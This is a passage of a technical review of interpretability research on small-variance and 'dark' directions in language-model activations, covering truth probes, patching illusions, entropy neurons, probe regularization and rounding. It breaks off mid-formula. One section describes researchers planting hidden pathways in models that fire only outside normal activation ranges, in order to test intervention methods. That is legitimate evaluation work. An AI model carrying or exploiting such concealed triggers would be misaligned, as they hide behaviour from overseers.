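Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes to separate true statements from false ones. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and they used its residual stream at the last token of each statement. At layer 25 of 32, they measured the share of the activations' variance along the probe's direction and the largest share along any direction perpendicular to it.

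| Statements | Truth direction | Largest perpendicular direction |
|---|---|---|
| A city is in a country | 17.0% | 29.3% |
| A city is not in a country | 13.6% | 8.5% |
| Two city facts joined by "and" | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| Count of cities in a country, from a list of two | 3.3% | 11.6% |
| The same, from a list of five | 1.1% | 42.6% |
| Counts for two countries, from a list of six | 1.1% | 34.8% |
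| Arithmetic with one operation | 1.0% | 32.6% |
| Arithmetic with two operations | 0.7% | 36.0% |
| Arithmetic with three operations | 0.5% | 28.2% |

The smallest of these shares, held by the truth direction for three-operation arithmetic, is still about 20 times the average, because the average direction in a 4,096-dimensional space holds 1/4,096 of the variance, or 0.024%. The larger shares would probably shrink in ordinary text, because the simple city statements all follow one template and differ in little except the place names and whether the statement is true.

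For several of the tasks with low shares, the probe didn't work very well. Poulis and colleagues scored probes by the probability that a random true statement ranks above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe for lists of five cities scored 0.82, and plots of its activations showed true and false statements thoroughly mixed. The task's low share may just mean that this layer has no strong linear truth direction for it.

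The best example of a readable direction with little variance comes from one-operation arithmetic. True and false equations separated clearly along a direction with 1% of the variance. The probe for this direction, trained only on equations, also scored 0.96 on average on the three simpler kinds of city statement, so it evidently detected something more general than arithmetic.

A 1% share doesn't prove that the information is in the small principal components, however. The variance along a direction u is a weighted average of the components' variances:

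variance along u = Σ (u·eᵢ)² λᵢ

where eᵢ is the direction of the i-th component. A direction with only 3% of its squared length along a component that holds 33% of the variance gets a 1% share from that component alone. To find out which components the probe needs, researchers would have to remove some of them and test it again.

Poulis and colleagues did not change activations along these directions, and they leave the connection to the model's behavior for future work. They also trained the probes on the correct answers, regardless of what the model would have answered, and they cite earlier research in which truth probes and model outputs disagreed. Their experiments therefore show that truth can be read from these directions, but not that the model uses them.

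### Choosing a direction by variance or by labels

The table also shows when PCA would find the truth direction without labels. For negated and joined city facts, the truth direction has more variance than any direction perpendicular to it, so PC1 must lie within 45° of it. For one-operation arithmetic, PC1 must have at least 32.6% of the variance, while the truth direction has only 1%. The formula above implies that the angle between them is at least 80°, so PC1 mostly reflects some other property of the equations.

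Contrasting paired inputs can make a small-variance property easier to find by removing unrelated variation. Suppose the topic of a question contributes a variance of 30 to the activations and the truth of an answer contributes 1. We can write each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and subtract one activation from the other to cancel the shared topic. Subtracting the average difference across questions from each result also removes the general effect of the words "yes" and "no". Whether "yes" was correct may then account for most of the remaining variance.

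In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues trained a probe on such pairs without labels for which answers were correct. The probe had to give the two versions probabilities that summed to 1, with one of them close to 1. In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues showed that a probe can meet these conditions with any yes-or-no property of the question, not only truth, as long as the probe's output flips between the two versions. When they added one of two irrelevant words to each text, the method could find a direction for the added word instead of the correct answer. Contrasting the two versions removes what they share, but the probe can still pick up another prominent property instead of the intended one.

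Labels make that less likely, but they can also lead a probe to the wrong direction. In layers 4 to 10, the probe that Poulis and colleagues trained on simple city facts was almost perfect on similar statements, but it classified almost all negated statements incorrectly, calling true ones false and false ones true. At layer 7, a direction whose meaning reverses under negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, compared with about 10% for a direction that works for both kinds of statement. The two directions explained equal shares at layer 12, and by the middle of the network the general direction was dominant.

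The probe direction also depends on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues asked the model whether each city statement was correct, the probe directions were almost perpendicular to those found for the same statements without the question. A probe trained on one prompt could therefore miss the direction that holds the same information under another.

### How patching can activate an unused direction

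Researchers can also choose a direction by its effect on the output, using patching. Instead of copying a whole activation from a source text into a target text, they copy only its position along a unit vector v:

patched activation = target + (source·v − target·v) v

Makelov and colleagues show how the output can change as though the target had the source's property even when the model does not represent that property along v.

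Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is +1 when a sentence has some property and −1 when it doesn't, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, but later layers set the output equal to it, so changing it would change the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant. The source activation is (1, 0) and the target activation is (−1, 0), so the output is 0 for both.

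Now let v = (1, 1)/√2, the diagonal between the two axes. The source's position along v is 1/√2 and the target's is −1/√2, a difference of √2. Moving the target by √2 along v adds (1, 1), which gives (0, 1) and raises the output from 0 to 1.

| Patch | Activation afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| First coordinate only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
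| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal direction | (0, 1) | 1 |

The disconnected coordinate determines how far the patch moves the activation, and the dormant one turns that movement into a change in the output. A probe could also read the property perfectly from the diagonal direction, so the direction passes both a probing test and a patching test even though the property never affects the output in normal use.

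A dormant direction is by definition a small-variance direction to which the model is sensitive, so the problem directly affects claims that small-variance directions matter. Lampinen and colleagues steered along the difference between two groups' average activations, which largely avoids the problem because a dormant direction contributes almost nothing to that difference.

### The effect in GPT-2

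Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 on a task that earlier researchers had analyzed in detail. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, and it should predict "Mary" as the recipient. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write to the residual stream whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers read this and copy the other name.

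The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it makes the model act as if the names had swapped places. They ran it on the residual stream after layer 8 and on the hidden units of that layer's feed-forward block. The earlier analysis had found no significant role for this block. Its 3,072 hidden units feed into only 768 residual dimensions, so changes along at least 2,304 independent directions cannot affect anything later in the model.

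Without patching, GPT-2 gives the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one. The table shows the average percentage by which each patch reduced the logarithm of this ratio. A 100% reduction would make the two names equally likely. The last column shows how often the patch made the wrong name more likely than the right one.

| What the researchers patched | Lead removed | Answers switched |
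|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward direction from DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All hidden units of the feed-forward block | −8% | 0% |
| Residual-stream direction from DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The feed-forward direction behaves like the diagonal in the two-dimensional example. It had a sizable effect, but most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part that later layers cannot read. Copying the feed-forward block's entire activation from the other sentence slightly increased the model's confidence in the right name. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

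The residual-stream direction passed these checks. Every later layer reads some part of the residual stream, so for this test Makelov and colleagues counted as "read" only the 192 dimensions used by three heads that copy names. Those dimensions contained 91% of the direction's length, compared with about half for a random direction. They also calculated the direction that would most shift those heads' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity with the direction from DAS was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for a typical pair of random directions. The earlier layers' output therefore matches what the later heads read, which is good evidence that the model relies on the direction.

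### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several of the researchers who developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that a direction the model relies on can also have a part that later layers don't use, because the natural variation in activations need not be limited to what those layers use.

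They apply the test to h₃ in the three-unit network. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the direction (0, 0, 1) splits into an unread part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a read part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). If the target input is 1 and the source input is 5, patching along h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching with the read part alone raises the output only to 1.8, which is 20% of the full change. The test therefore seems to reject h₃, even though the network uses it.

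That result depends on the length of the read part, which is only about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues define their patch by the line the read part spans, which means rescaling the read part to length 1. Rescaling removes the discrepancy, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that it would make the discrepancy larger. The patched activation becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. But the three-unit network is too simple to show whether the test works. Its output depends on only one combination of hidden units, so the misleading direction has the same read part as h₃, apart from its length, and also passes the test.

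Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that calling one direction real and the other illusory is somewhat arbitrary in their example, because rotating the hidden layer can give the misleading direction the role of h₃. They argue that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components.

Wu and colleagues also doubt the GPT-2 evidence. They consider a direction that switches 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything, because their own studies routinely reach much higher rates, such as about 85% in one reasoning experiment. They add that a patch could halve a tiny lead, taking a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues answer this kind of objection by pointing out that several components often contribute to one answer, so three components with effects of this size could together switch it.

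A second experiment by Makelov and colleagues, on factual recall, is easier to criticize. They trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, for example to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the source's answer, and that there is no reason to expect it to work for other facts.

Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and got similar results, with 70% of answers switched in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward block. The two teams therefore agree on most of the facts but disagree about what to call them. Copying the block's whole activation did nothing to reduce the lead, and this is the most informative result on whether the model relies on the direction. The block could still carry the information in two parts that exactly cancel, but Makelov and colleagues think this is implausible for every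 feed-forward block where such a direction exists.

### The angle between predictions and high-variance directions

Another argument about whether small-variance directions are used starts from the unembedding, which scores each token by the dot product of its vector with the final activation. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* measures the angle between the winning token's vector and the main variance axes in ten instruction-tuned models. The angle, averaged over layers and models, was 83.8° for short questions with fixed answers, 86.7° for story openings and 85.8° for a mixture of languages, code and mathematics.

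Guda, the paper's author, finds this striking because the whole residual stream feeds into the unembedding. On this interpretation, the directions with the most variance point largely away from the prediction. Guda suggests that models arrange their activations this way to protect the prediction from interference.

But in thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. Makelov and colleagues give the relevant baselines. A random direction in d dimensions has a typical cosine of 1/√d with any one axis, and √(k/d) with a subspace of k axes. The models in the paper have widths from 2,880 to 8,192, for which these formulas give the following angles:

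| Axes in the comparison | Width 2,880 | Width 4,096 | Width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.9° | 89.1° | 89.4° |
| 4 | 87.9° | 88.2° | 88.7° |
| 12 | 86.3° | 86.9° | 87.8° |
| 50 | 82.4° | 83.7° | 85.5° |

If the reported angles are to single axes, the winning token's vector is closer to the main axes than a random direction would be. At a width of 4,096, an angle of 83.8° gives a squared cosine about 48 times the value expected for a random direction. If the angles are to a subspace of a few dozen axes, they are close to what chance would produce. Neither case suggests that the model turns its predictions away from high-variance directions.

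At the last layer, the angle between the winning token's vector and the main axes fell to about 73° for the short questions. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions would form an angle that small only with a subspace spanned by about 350 axes. The vector therefore seems to be substantially more aligned with the main axes than chance would explain.

The angle also doesn't account for how far activations spread along each axis. If an axis is at 83.8° to the token's vector and has a standard deviation of 30, a change of one standard deviation along it shifts the position along that vector by about 30 × 0.108 = 3.2. That is more than three times the shift from a perfectly aligned axis with a standard deviation of 1.

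### Rotating the directions during generation

The paper's interventions provide better evidence about whether the model uses small-variance directions. Guda removes the winning token's direction from the activations, then applies PCA to what is left, using one activation per prompt. The leading components (up to 12) form a subspace called D, the next (up to 16) form S, and everything else, about 99% or more of the dimensions, is F.

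Guda then rotated the activations within one subspace at every step while ten models continued story openings. The rotation preserves the activation's length but scrambles its direction within the subspace. Among runs that differed from the original, rotating D changed the first new token in 64%, compared with 28% for S and 23% for the leading components of F. Rotating D also often changed the kind of response, for example from continuing a story to commenting on it. Rotating 12 random directions left about two-thirds of the continuations essentially the same.

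This would be expected if high-variance directions matter more, but a rotation also moves activations further in a subspace where they are larger. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model is more sensitive to a fixed-size change in D than in F.

F was essential to the output. Guda rotated the directions within F along which activations changed most from one generated token to the next, usually 64 of them, and the output became incoherent in 92% of cases. Replacing the current F with its value from the previous token also destroyed the output in every model tested. That value came from a normal step of the same model, so the damage is harder to attribute to an artificial value along a dormant direction. However, an old F combined with a new D and S is still an unusual activation.

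These essential directions have little variance only across the last tokens of different prompts. Guda chose them because they vary a lot from token to token, so PCA on every token of a text might rank them near the top. The experiment therefore shows that ranking directions by variance across prompts can miss some that the model needs, but not that those directions have small variance in general.

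## Directions that the output layer barely reads

So far, a small direction has meant one along which activations vary little. A direction can also be small because the unembedding multiplies it by a small number. Activations can vary a lot along such a direction and hardly change the token scores, so researchers who view activations through the output layer will overlook it.

### What the logit lens misses

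Singular value decomposition splits the unembedding W into separate channels:

W = g₁c₁v₁ᵀ + g₂c₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each vᵢ is a direction of length 1 in the residual stream, and each cᵢ is a pattern of score changes across the vocabulary, also of length 1. The singular values g₁ ≥ g₂ ≥ … depend only on the weights, not on the text. Moving the activation a distance x along vᵢ shifts the scores a distance gᵢx along cᵢ.

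The scores typically shift by gᵢ times the activations' standard deviation along vᵢ, so a direction can rank near the top in PCA and still hardly affect the scores if its gᵢ is small.

The logit lens is a popular way to interpret a network's middle layers. *What do your logits know?* (2026) explains that it makes a provisional prediction by applying the unembedding to an intermediate activation, as if the remaining layers would add nothing. Information along a direction where the unembedding has a small singular value barely affects that prediction, even if later attention and feed-forward blocks depend on it. A variant, the tuned lens, first applies a learned linear map, which could move some of this information into directions that the unembedding reads more strongly.

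As an extreme example, the first token's massive activation in Llama 2 13B lies almost entirely along directions that the unembedding barely reads. PCA on all tokens would rank its direction near the top, but the activation would barely affect the logit lens's output.

### Filtering Llama 2 by singular value

The finding about the 13B model comes from *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024), which divided the unembedding's directions into 20 equal bands, from the largest singular values to the smallest. Cancedda called the last band, or 5% of the directions, "dark", by analogy with dark matter. In Llama 2 13B, which has a width of 5,120, each band contains 256 directions.

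Cancedda suspected that models might use the dark band to store long-range information without disturbing the next prediction. Alternatively, useless components might have been writing their output there, where it would do no harm. To find out, Cancedda kept only the first k bands of an activation and measured the loss on 405 English prompts. If the dark band held only noise, removing it should have made little difference.

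Two early feed-forward blocks were far more sensitive to this filtering than the rest. For the one in layer 3, the loss stayed high until the filter kept the very last band of directions. Filtering the residual stream just after layer 3 also did a lot of damage, even when the filter removed few directions. A narrower filter, which removed only directions that were dark for both the embedding and the unembedding, was still more harmful than removing random directions until about layers 20 to 25.

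### Tracing the damage to the first token

In a second test, Cancedda swapped the filtered part of each activation with the corresponding part from another prompt, at the same layer and token position. Every prompt began with the same BOS token, whose activation cannot depend on later tokens, so the swap left that activation unchanged and scrambled all the others.

The loss no longer dropped sharply when the filter spared the last band. The sharp drop returned when Cancedda filtered only the BOS token, so most of the damage came from losing the attention sink. The feed-forward block in layer 3 writes the sink's long, dark vector, which works well as a sink because it hardly affects the prediction.

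Cancedda then kept the dark band and removed the five bands above it, which hold 1,280 directions, or 25% of the total. Doing this after layer 12 raised the loss from 2.47 to 2.74, a 31% rise in perplexity. The model could still predict text fairly well without those directions, but only if the filter kept the 256 directions with the smallest singular values, which truncation by singular value would remove first.

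The generated text shows the same contrast. When a filter after layer 3 removed dark directions, the model responded to a prompt about watching grizzly bears with fragments such as "The EA, a GS, the E". It wrote a coherent paragraph about bears when the filter removed 10% of the directions but kept the dark band.

### Copying and using context

Average loss on ordinary text can hide damage to a particular ability. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether the dark band has a second function. They left the first token untouched throughout.

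They gave models 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens, which models can normally copy almost perfectly. They then swapped the dark parts of activations between sequences in four consecutive layers. In Qwen3-8B, copying accuracy fell nearly to zero for many choices of layers. As a control, they swapped directions with middling singular values, chosen to raise the loss on ordinary text by the same amount, and copying remained largely intact.

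In another experiment, the researchers shuffled the dark parts between positions within each text, at layers 20 to 23. They used passages containing a false fact and measured how often the model preferred the passage's answer to the true one. For comparison, they also asked yes-or-no questions without a passage, which the model had to answer from memory.

| Model and test | Intact | Dark band shuffled | Control shuffled |
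|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, passages (NQ-Swap) | 88% | 22% | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B, passages (ConflictQA) | 98% | 54% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, facts about cities | 100% | 99% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, passages (NQ-Swap) | 83% | 65% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, passages (ConflictQA) | 96% | 92% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, facts about cities | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In Qwen, shuffling the dark band mostly damaged the model's use of context, while the control mostly damaged recall. The effect was much weaker in Llama. Enlarging the dark part of the activations also made both models follow the passage more often, at least for moderate changes, and shrinking it made them follow it less often.

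The dark band probably carries information about the context, though Kuleshova and colleagues don't know how later layers use it. Broken attention sinks are a less likely explanation for the shuffling results. Protecting the first token may not protect every sink, because some Qwen models seem to have extreme activations at later positions too, and shuffling could have moved those sinks. But broken sinks should also have harmed Qwen's recall and its predictions of ordinary text, and neither changed much in most of the tests.

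### Neurons that adjust confidence

A direction in the final activation that the unembedding does not read can still affect the prediction, because the model normalizes the activation before computing the scores. Suppose the activation has length 10 and, after normalization, one token's score is 2 higher than another's. If a neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 10 in a direction the unembedding does not read, the activation's length rises to 14.1, and normalization shrinks everything else by a further factor of 1.41. The gap between the scores falls to 1.41, and the odds between the two tokens fall from 7.4 to 1 to about 4.1 to 1. The ranking stays the same, but the prediction is less confident.

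Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, showed that some neurons write mainly to directions that the output layer barely reads. These "entropy neurons" are in the last feed-forward block and have large output weights, but little direct effect on the next-token scores. GPT-2's unembedding has 768 singular values, which drop almost to zero around the 755th. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively to the dozen or so directions after that point.

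The researchers measured how much of each neuron's effect passes through normalization by fixing the neuron at its average value and recording the change in loss, first with the normalization factor free to change and then with it frozen. Freezing the factor made no significant difference for random neurons. For the strongest entropy neurons, normalization accounted for about 80% of the effect in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in Pythia and Gemma.

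These neurons act as a hedge, slightly increasing the loss when the model is right but preventing large losses when it is confidently wrong. For example, when GPT-2 reads a passage for the second time, it becomes very confident about what comes next, and one entropy neuron becomes more active. Holding that neuron at its earlier average reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%.

Training may affect how many directions the output layer barely reads. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether training used dropout. The version with dropout had lower singular values, especially among the ten or so smallest. They suggest that dropout encourages the model to store information redundantly, which leaves some directions with little separate effect on the scores.

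### Small differences between likely tokens

The unembedding's smallest singular values can also mislead without any help from normalization. A singular value measures score changes across the whole vocabulary, but a prediction depends mostly on a few plausible tokens. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, makes this precise by writing two quantities as sums over pairs of tokens. If δₜ is the change in token t's score, pₜ is its probability and V is the vocabulary size, then

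total score change = (1/V) Σ (δₜ − δᵤ)²

prediction change ≈ ½ Σ pₜpᵤ (δₜ − δᵤ)²

The first formula counts every pair of tokens equally, and the second weights each pair by its probabilities. Suppose "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of one half. Raising one score by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 gives a total score change of 0.02 and a prediction change of 0.005. The same adjustment to two very unlikely tokens gives the same total score change but almost no prediction change.

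Xu tested this in ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families by replacing the part of the final activation in the dark band with its average. This moved the scores less than random changes of the same length did, but it changed the predictions and the loss several times as much on average. Xu held the normalization factor fixed, so entropy neurons cannot explain the result. The dark band contained several times the expected 5% of the squared length of the difference vector between the two most likely tokens.

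The dark band changed the prediction more than random directions did in only 47 to 68% of documents, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the excess loss. But in every model, deleting the directions with the smallest singular values from the unembedding raised the loss more than deleting random directions did. The output layer therefore barely reads these directions when it computes the average token score, but they can still affect the choice between two likely words.

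### Concept directions in activations and in the vocabulary

In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested where concepts lie in the unembedding's spectrum. For each of 27 concepts, such as male versus female or country versus capital, they ran pairs of words through 17 models. They computed each concept's direction as the average difference between the final-layer activations for the paired words.

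They compared these directions with the eigenvectors of the unembedding's covariance, which are essentially the vᵢ above, ranked by squared singular value. The variance here is that of the tokens' unembedding vectors, not of the activations. Starting with the largest eigenvalue, they added up each concept direction's squared length along successive eigenvectors until they reached half the total. On average, those eigenvectors held 92.6% of the unembedding's variance, compared with 75.8% for random directions, so the concept directions were concentrated in the low-variance eigenvectors.

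The pattern is less universal than the paper suggests. Llama 3.2 1B and 3B showed practically no difference from random directions, and OLMoE showed the reverse pattern. A second score was negative in all 17 models, which Acharya and colleagues interpret as concentration in the tail. But random directions also get negative scores, because they spread their length evenly while the leading eigenvectors hold more than an equal share of the variance. Acharya and colleagues also trained probes to check that the result didn't depend on subtracting activations. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe directions scored −0.185, close to the −0.175 for random directions.

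In four models, the result reversed when the researchers subtracted the unembedding vectors of paired words instead of their activations. These differences were concentrated in the high-variance part, with an average score of about +0.07, compared with −0.10 for random pairs of tokens. The researchers suggest that models keep concepts in low-variance directions while processing text and use high-variance ones to choose words. A simpler partial explanation may be that the final activation at the word "king" mainly has to predict what follows "king", so it need not differ from the activation at "queen" in the same way as the two words' unembedding vectors do.

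Steering experiments gave some support to the idea that the output layer barely reads some directions. In Gemma 2 2B, adding the part of a concept direction in the top tenth of the spectrum raised perplexity by 4.8%, compared with 1.8% for the part in the bottom tenth. Llama models showed a similar difference, but Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral 7B did not.

The bottom tenth also holds a good deal of grammatical information. In Llama 3.2 3B, probes limited to it identified parts of speech with 57.6% accuracy, although it contains only 2.1% of the unembedding's variance. Probes reached 62.8% on the top tenth, 58.4% on a random subspace of the same size, and 83.5% on the full activation.

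*From Stories to Features* found that activations can vary more along concept directions than along random ones. These directions can still have little effect on the unembedding's output, so none of this shows that activations vary little along them.

### Small singular values inside the network

*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compared the singular values of the matrices inside attention and feed-forward blocks with the distribution that random matrix theory predicts for untrained, random weights. In several kinds of trained matrix, both the largest and the smallest singular values departed from this distribution.

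One experiment tested whether the small singular values in Pythia 410M mattered by dividing each matrix's singular values into ten equal groups and setting one group to zero in every matrix of the same type. Removing the largest tenth always did considerable damage. In the two feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing some of the middle groups. Attention output matrices depended on few of their singular values.

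A small singular value can be something the network has learned. In a matrix that isn't square, random initialization leaves all the singular values well above zero, so a small one must come from training. In one of BERT's feed-forward matrices, directions with very small singular values aligned with principal components of the incoming activations, with cosines above 0.5. If activations vary widely along such a direction, even a small singular value may pass on an important signal.

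Fine-tuning seemed to make the small singular values more important. When Staats and colleagues removed the smallest tenth of BERT's singular values before fine-tuning it to answer yes-or-no questions, its accuracy barely changed, but it fell sharply when they removed them after fine-tuning. The conference version of *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that the smallest tenth can be the third most influential part of the spectrum after fine-tuning.

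Staats and colleagues use this to explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether removing small singular values is harmful. They also warn that pruning a model after alignment training could undo some of that training, though they did not test this. However, BERT could adapt to the removal only if it was fine-tuned afterwards. The small values may therefore have mattered from the start, as they did in Pythia without any fine-tuning.

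## What low dimension can and cannot limit in principle

The experiments so far tested particular models and directions, but some limits follow from mathematics alone and apply to any model. If activations never vary along a direction, recording them cannot show how later layers would respond to a change along it. If they vary only slightly, the information can still be fully recovered unless a regularization penalty, too little data or rounding prevents this. If activations fill only some of the available dimensions, what researchers can recover depends heavily on how many features are active at once.

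### Directions that never vary

Suppose every recorded activation has position 5 along a direction u, and a later layer computes

output = w × (position along u) + b

If every activation has position 5 along a direction u, and a layer computes w times that position plus b, its output is the same every time. An output of 10 fits w = 2 and b = 0, but also w = 0 and b = 10, and the two would give different outputs at position 6. No amount of such data can determine w. *Double Descent* (2024) discusses linear models with nonidentifiable parameters of this kind. Fitting software still returns a value for w. A method that penalizes large weights will return zero because of that penalty, so the zero is not evidence that the layer ignores u.

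Researchers can look up w in the model's weights, or move an activation along u and watch the output. Either way, they learn how the model would respond to activations that none of their texts produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call a departure from the model's normal activations harmless if later layers ignore it and pernicious if it triggers computation that doesn't normally occur.

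An intervention can produce an activation that never occurs naturally, even if natural activations vary along every direction it changes. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1). Each coordinate has a value that occurs naturally, but the point is about 1.41 from the center and so lies outside the disc.

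Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models to see how often interventions would trigger them. Each planted unit turned on only when the activation along a chosen direction exceeded its highest value on any benchmark prompt. Half of these directions came from the 200 with the least variance. The models' answers to the benchmark prompts didn't change, so ordinary runs didn't reveal the pathways.

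The researchers then used distributed alignment search, the method Makelov and colleagues examined, to find directions that would switch a predicted pronoun between "he" and "she". For the three more visible kinds of pathway, 81 to 100% of the successful switches got most of their effect from the planted units. Measuring the distance from the patched activation to the nearest natural activation did worse than chance at identifying these cases.

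Models without planted pathways gave more reassuring results. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on later units going outside their normal range. The exception was a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, where the share was about 30% when Liu and Chen barred the search from the leading principal components and the direction that normally carried the information. The true rates could be higher, because the test is unreliable when every unit stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

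### Directions that vary a little

Stretching or shrinking a direction loses no information, because a linear probe can adjust its weights to compensate. Let M be any invertible matrix and z = Mx the transformed activation. For a probe that predicts w·x + b, define new weights v = (M⁻¹)ᵀw. Then

v·z + b = wᵀM⁻¹Mx + b = w·x + b

Any prediction a probe can make from x can therefore also be made from z, and vice versa because M is invertible. A probe with no penalty on its weights is trained only for accuracy, so it can be equally accurate with either version. Rescaling a direction's variance from 100 to 0.01 doesn't change the accuracy the probe can reach.

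Stretching also enlarges noise. Whitening, for example, rescales every principal component to a variance of 1. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) describes activations that consist of three meaningful variables plus a little noise. The three variables explain over 95% of the variation in the top three whitened components, but less than 30% in the top 64, because most of those are enlarged noise.

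Rescaling the components changes the probe's direction but not its predictions. Suppose two components with variances of 100 and 0.01 contribute equally to a prediction. Their standard deviations are 10 and 0.1, so the smaller one needs 100 times the weight, and 99.99% of the probe's squared length lies along it. Steering by one unit along the probe's direction moves the activation about ten standard deviations along the small component. This may be one reason why unregularized probes favor features that are unfaithful under intervention, as *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found.

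### Penalties and finite samples

Most probes do have a penalty. Ridge regression, a common choice, minimizes the average squared error plus α times the sum of the squared weights. If a component has variance λ and covariance c with the target, its weight is c/λ without the penalty and c/(λ + α) with it. The fraction kept is

λ / (λ + α)

*A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) gives the same factor in terms of singular values. For a penalty of α = 1:

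| Variance of the component | Weight kept | Weight kept if all activations are 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 1 | 50% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 50% |

The last column shows that the penalty's effect depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying them all by 10 doesn't change the information they contain, but it raises the smallest component's share from 1% to 50%. If a ridge probe fails to find a property, the penalty may be the cause.

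If only one component predicts the property and the others get no weight, shrinking its weight makes the probe's outputs too small but keeps them in the right order. The order changes when the probe combines several components, because the penalty shifts the balance towards those with large variance. *Envelope-Guided Regularization for Improved Prediction in High-Dimensional Multivariate Regression* (2025) explains that dropping the low-variance components altogether, the practice Jolliffe criticized, is stricter than ridge regression because it gives them zero weight.

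The main reason for using a penalty is that samples are finite. *Maximum Likelihood Ridge Regression* (2022) shows that the sampling error of a fitted weight grows as the component's variance shrinks. With n tokens and noise of variance σ² in the target, the weight on a component with variance λ has a typical error of σ/√(nλ). For σ = 1 and 10,000 tokens, the error is 0.001 when the component's variance is 100 and 0.1 when it is 0.01. However, multiplying each error by the component's standard deviation gives 0.01 in both cases, so the two errors affect the predictions equally.

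Sampling error in the predictions therefore depends on how many components the probe uses, not on their variances. Fitting a probe on all 4,096 dimensions with 10,000 tokens adds an expected squared error of at least 41% of σ². A penalty reduces this error, but mostly by suppressing the small-variance components, whether or not they carry information.

Rare features may also be missing from the sample. A feature that occurs on one token in 10,000 has a 44% chance of not occurring in a sample of 8,192 tokens. Its direction may then have no variance in the sample, and no change to the probe can recover it. A sample with fewer tokens than dimensions always has some directions with no measured variance.

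### Rounding

Computers also round activations. Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with about eight significant binary digits. The numbers it can represent are 0.0078 apart between 1 and 2, but 2 apart between 256 and 512. If a coordinate has an average of 300 and a standard deviation of 0.5, about 95% of its values round to exactly 300, which erases the differences among them. A coordinate with the same standard deviation but an average of zero loses almost nothing, because rounding changes each value by at most about 0.4%.

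Rounding can therefore erase small variation in a coordinate only when the coordinate's values are large. Massive activations are an extreme case. The largest one in Llama 2 7B is about 2,600, and bfloat16 numbers near that size are 16 apart, so adding 3 to a stored value of 2,608 would leave it unchanged.

Rounding affects directions less when they are spread over many coordinates. In a 4,096-dimensional stream, a step of length 1 along an evenly spread direction changes each coordinate by 1/64, or about 0.016. If the coordinates are between 4 and 8, where bfloat16 numbers are 0.031 apart, many of them won't change after rounding, but others will cross a rounding boundary. If the rounding errors are unrelated, the measured position along the direction will be off by only about 0.009.

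Where the rounding happens also matters. If the model computes in bfloat16, later layers lose the same information the researcher does. If only the saved copy is in bfloat16, the model may use differences that the researcher can't see. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem at the output. In bfloat16, many gaps between competing answers' scores became exactly zero and the rest were about 0.1 or larger, so the paper used scores computed in 32-bit precision instead.

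### More features than dimensions

Now suppose the activations fill only r of the d dimensions. Researchers lose nothing by ignoring the rest, at least for text like the sample. But r dimensions may still hold far more than r features, because a network can give its features overlapping directions. This arrangement is called superposition. If feature j has strength zⱼ and direction aⱼ of length 1, then

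x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

and reading feature i with a dot product gives

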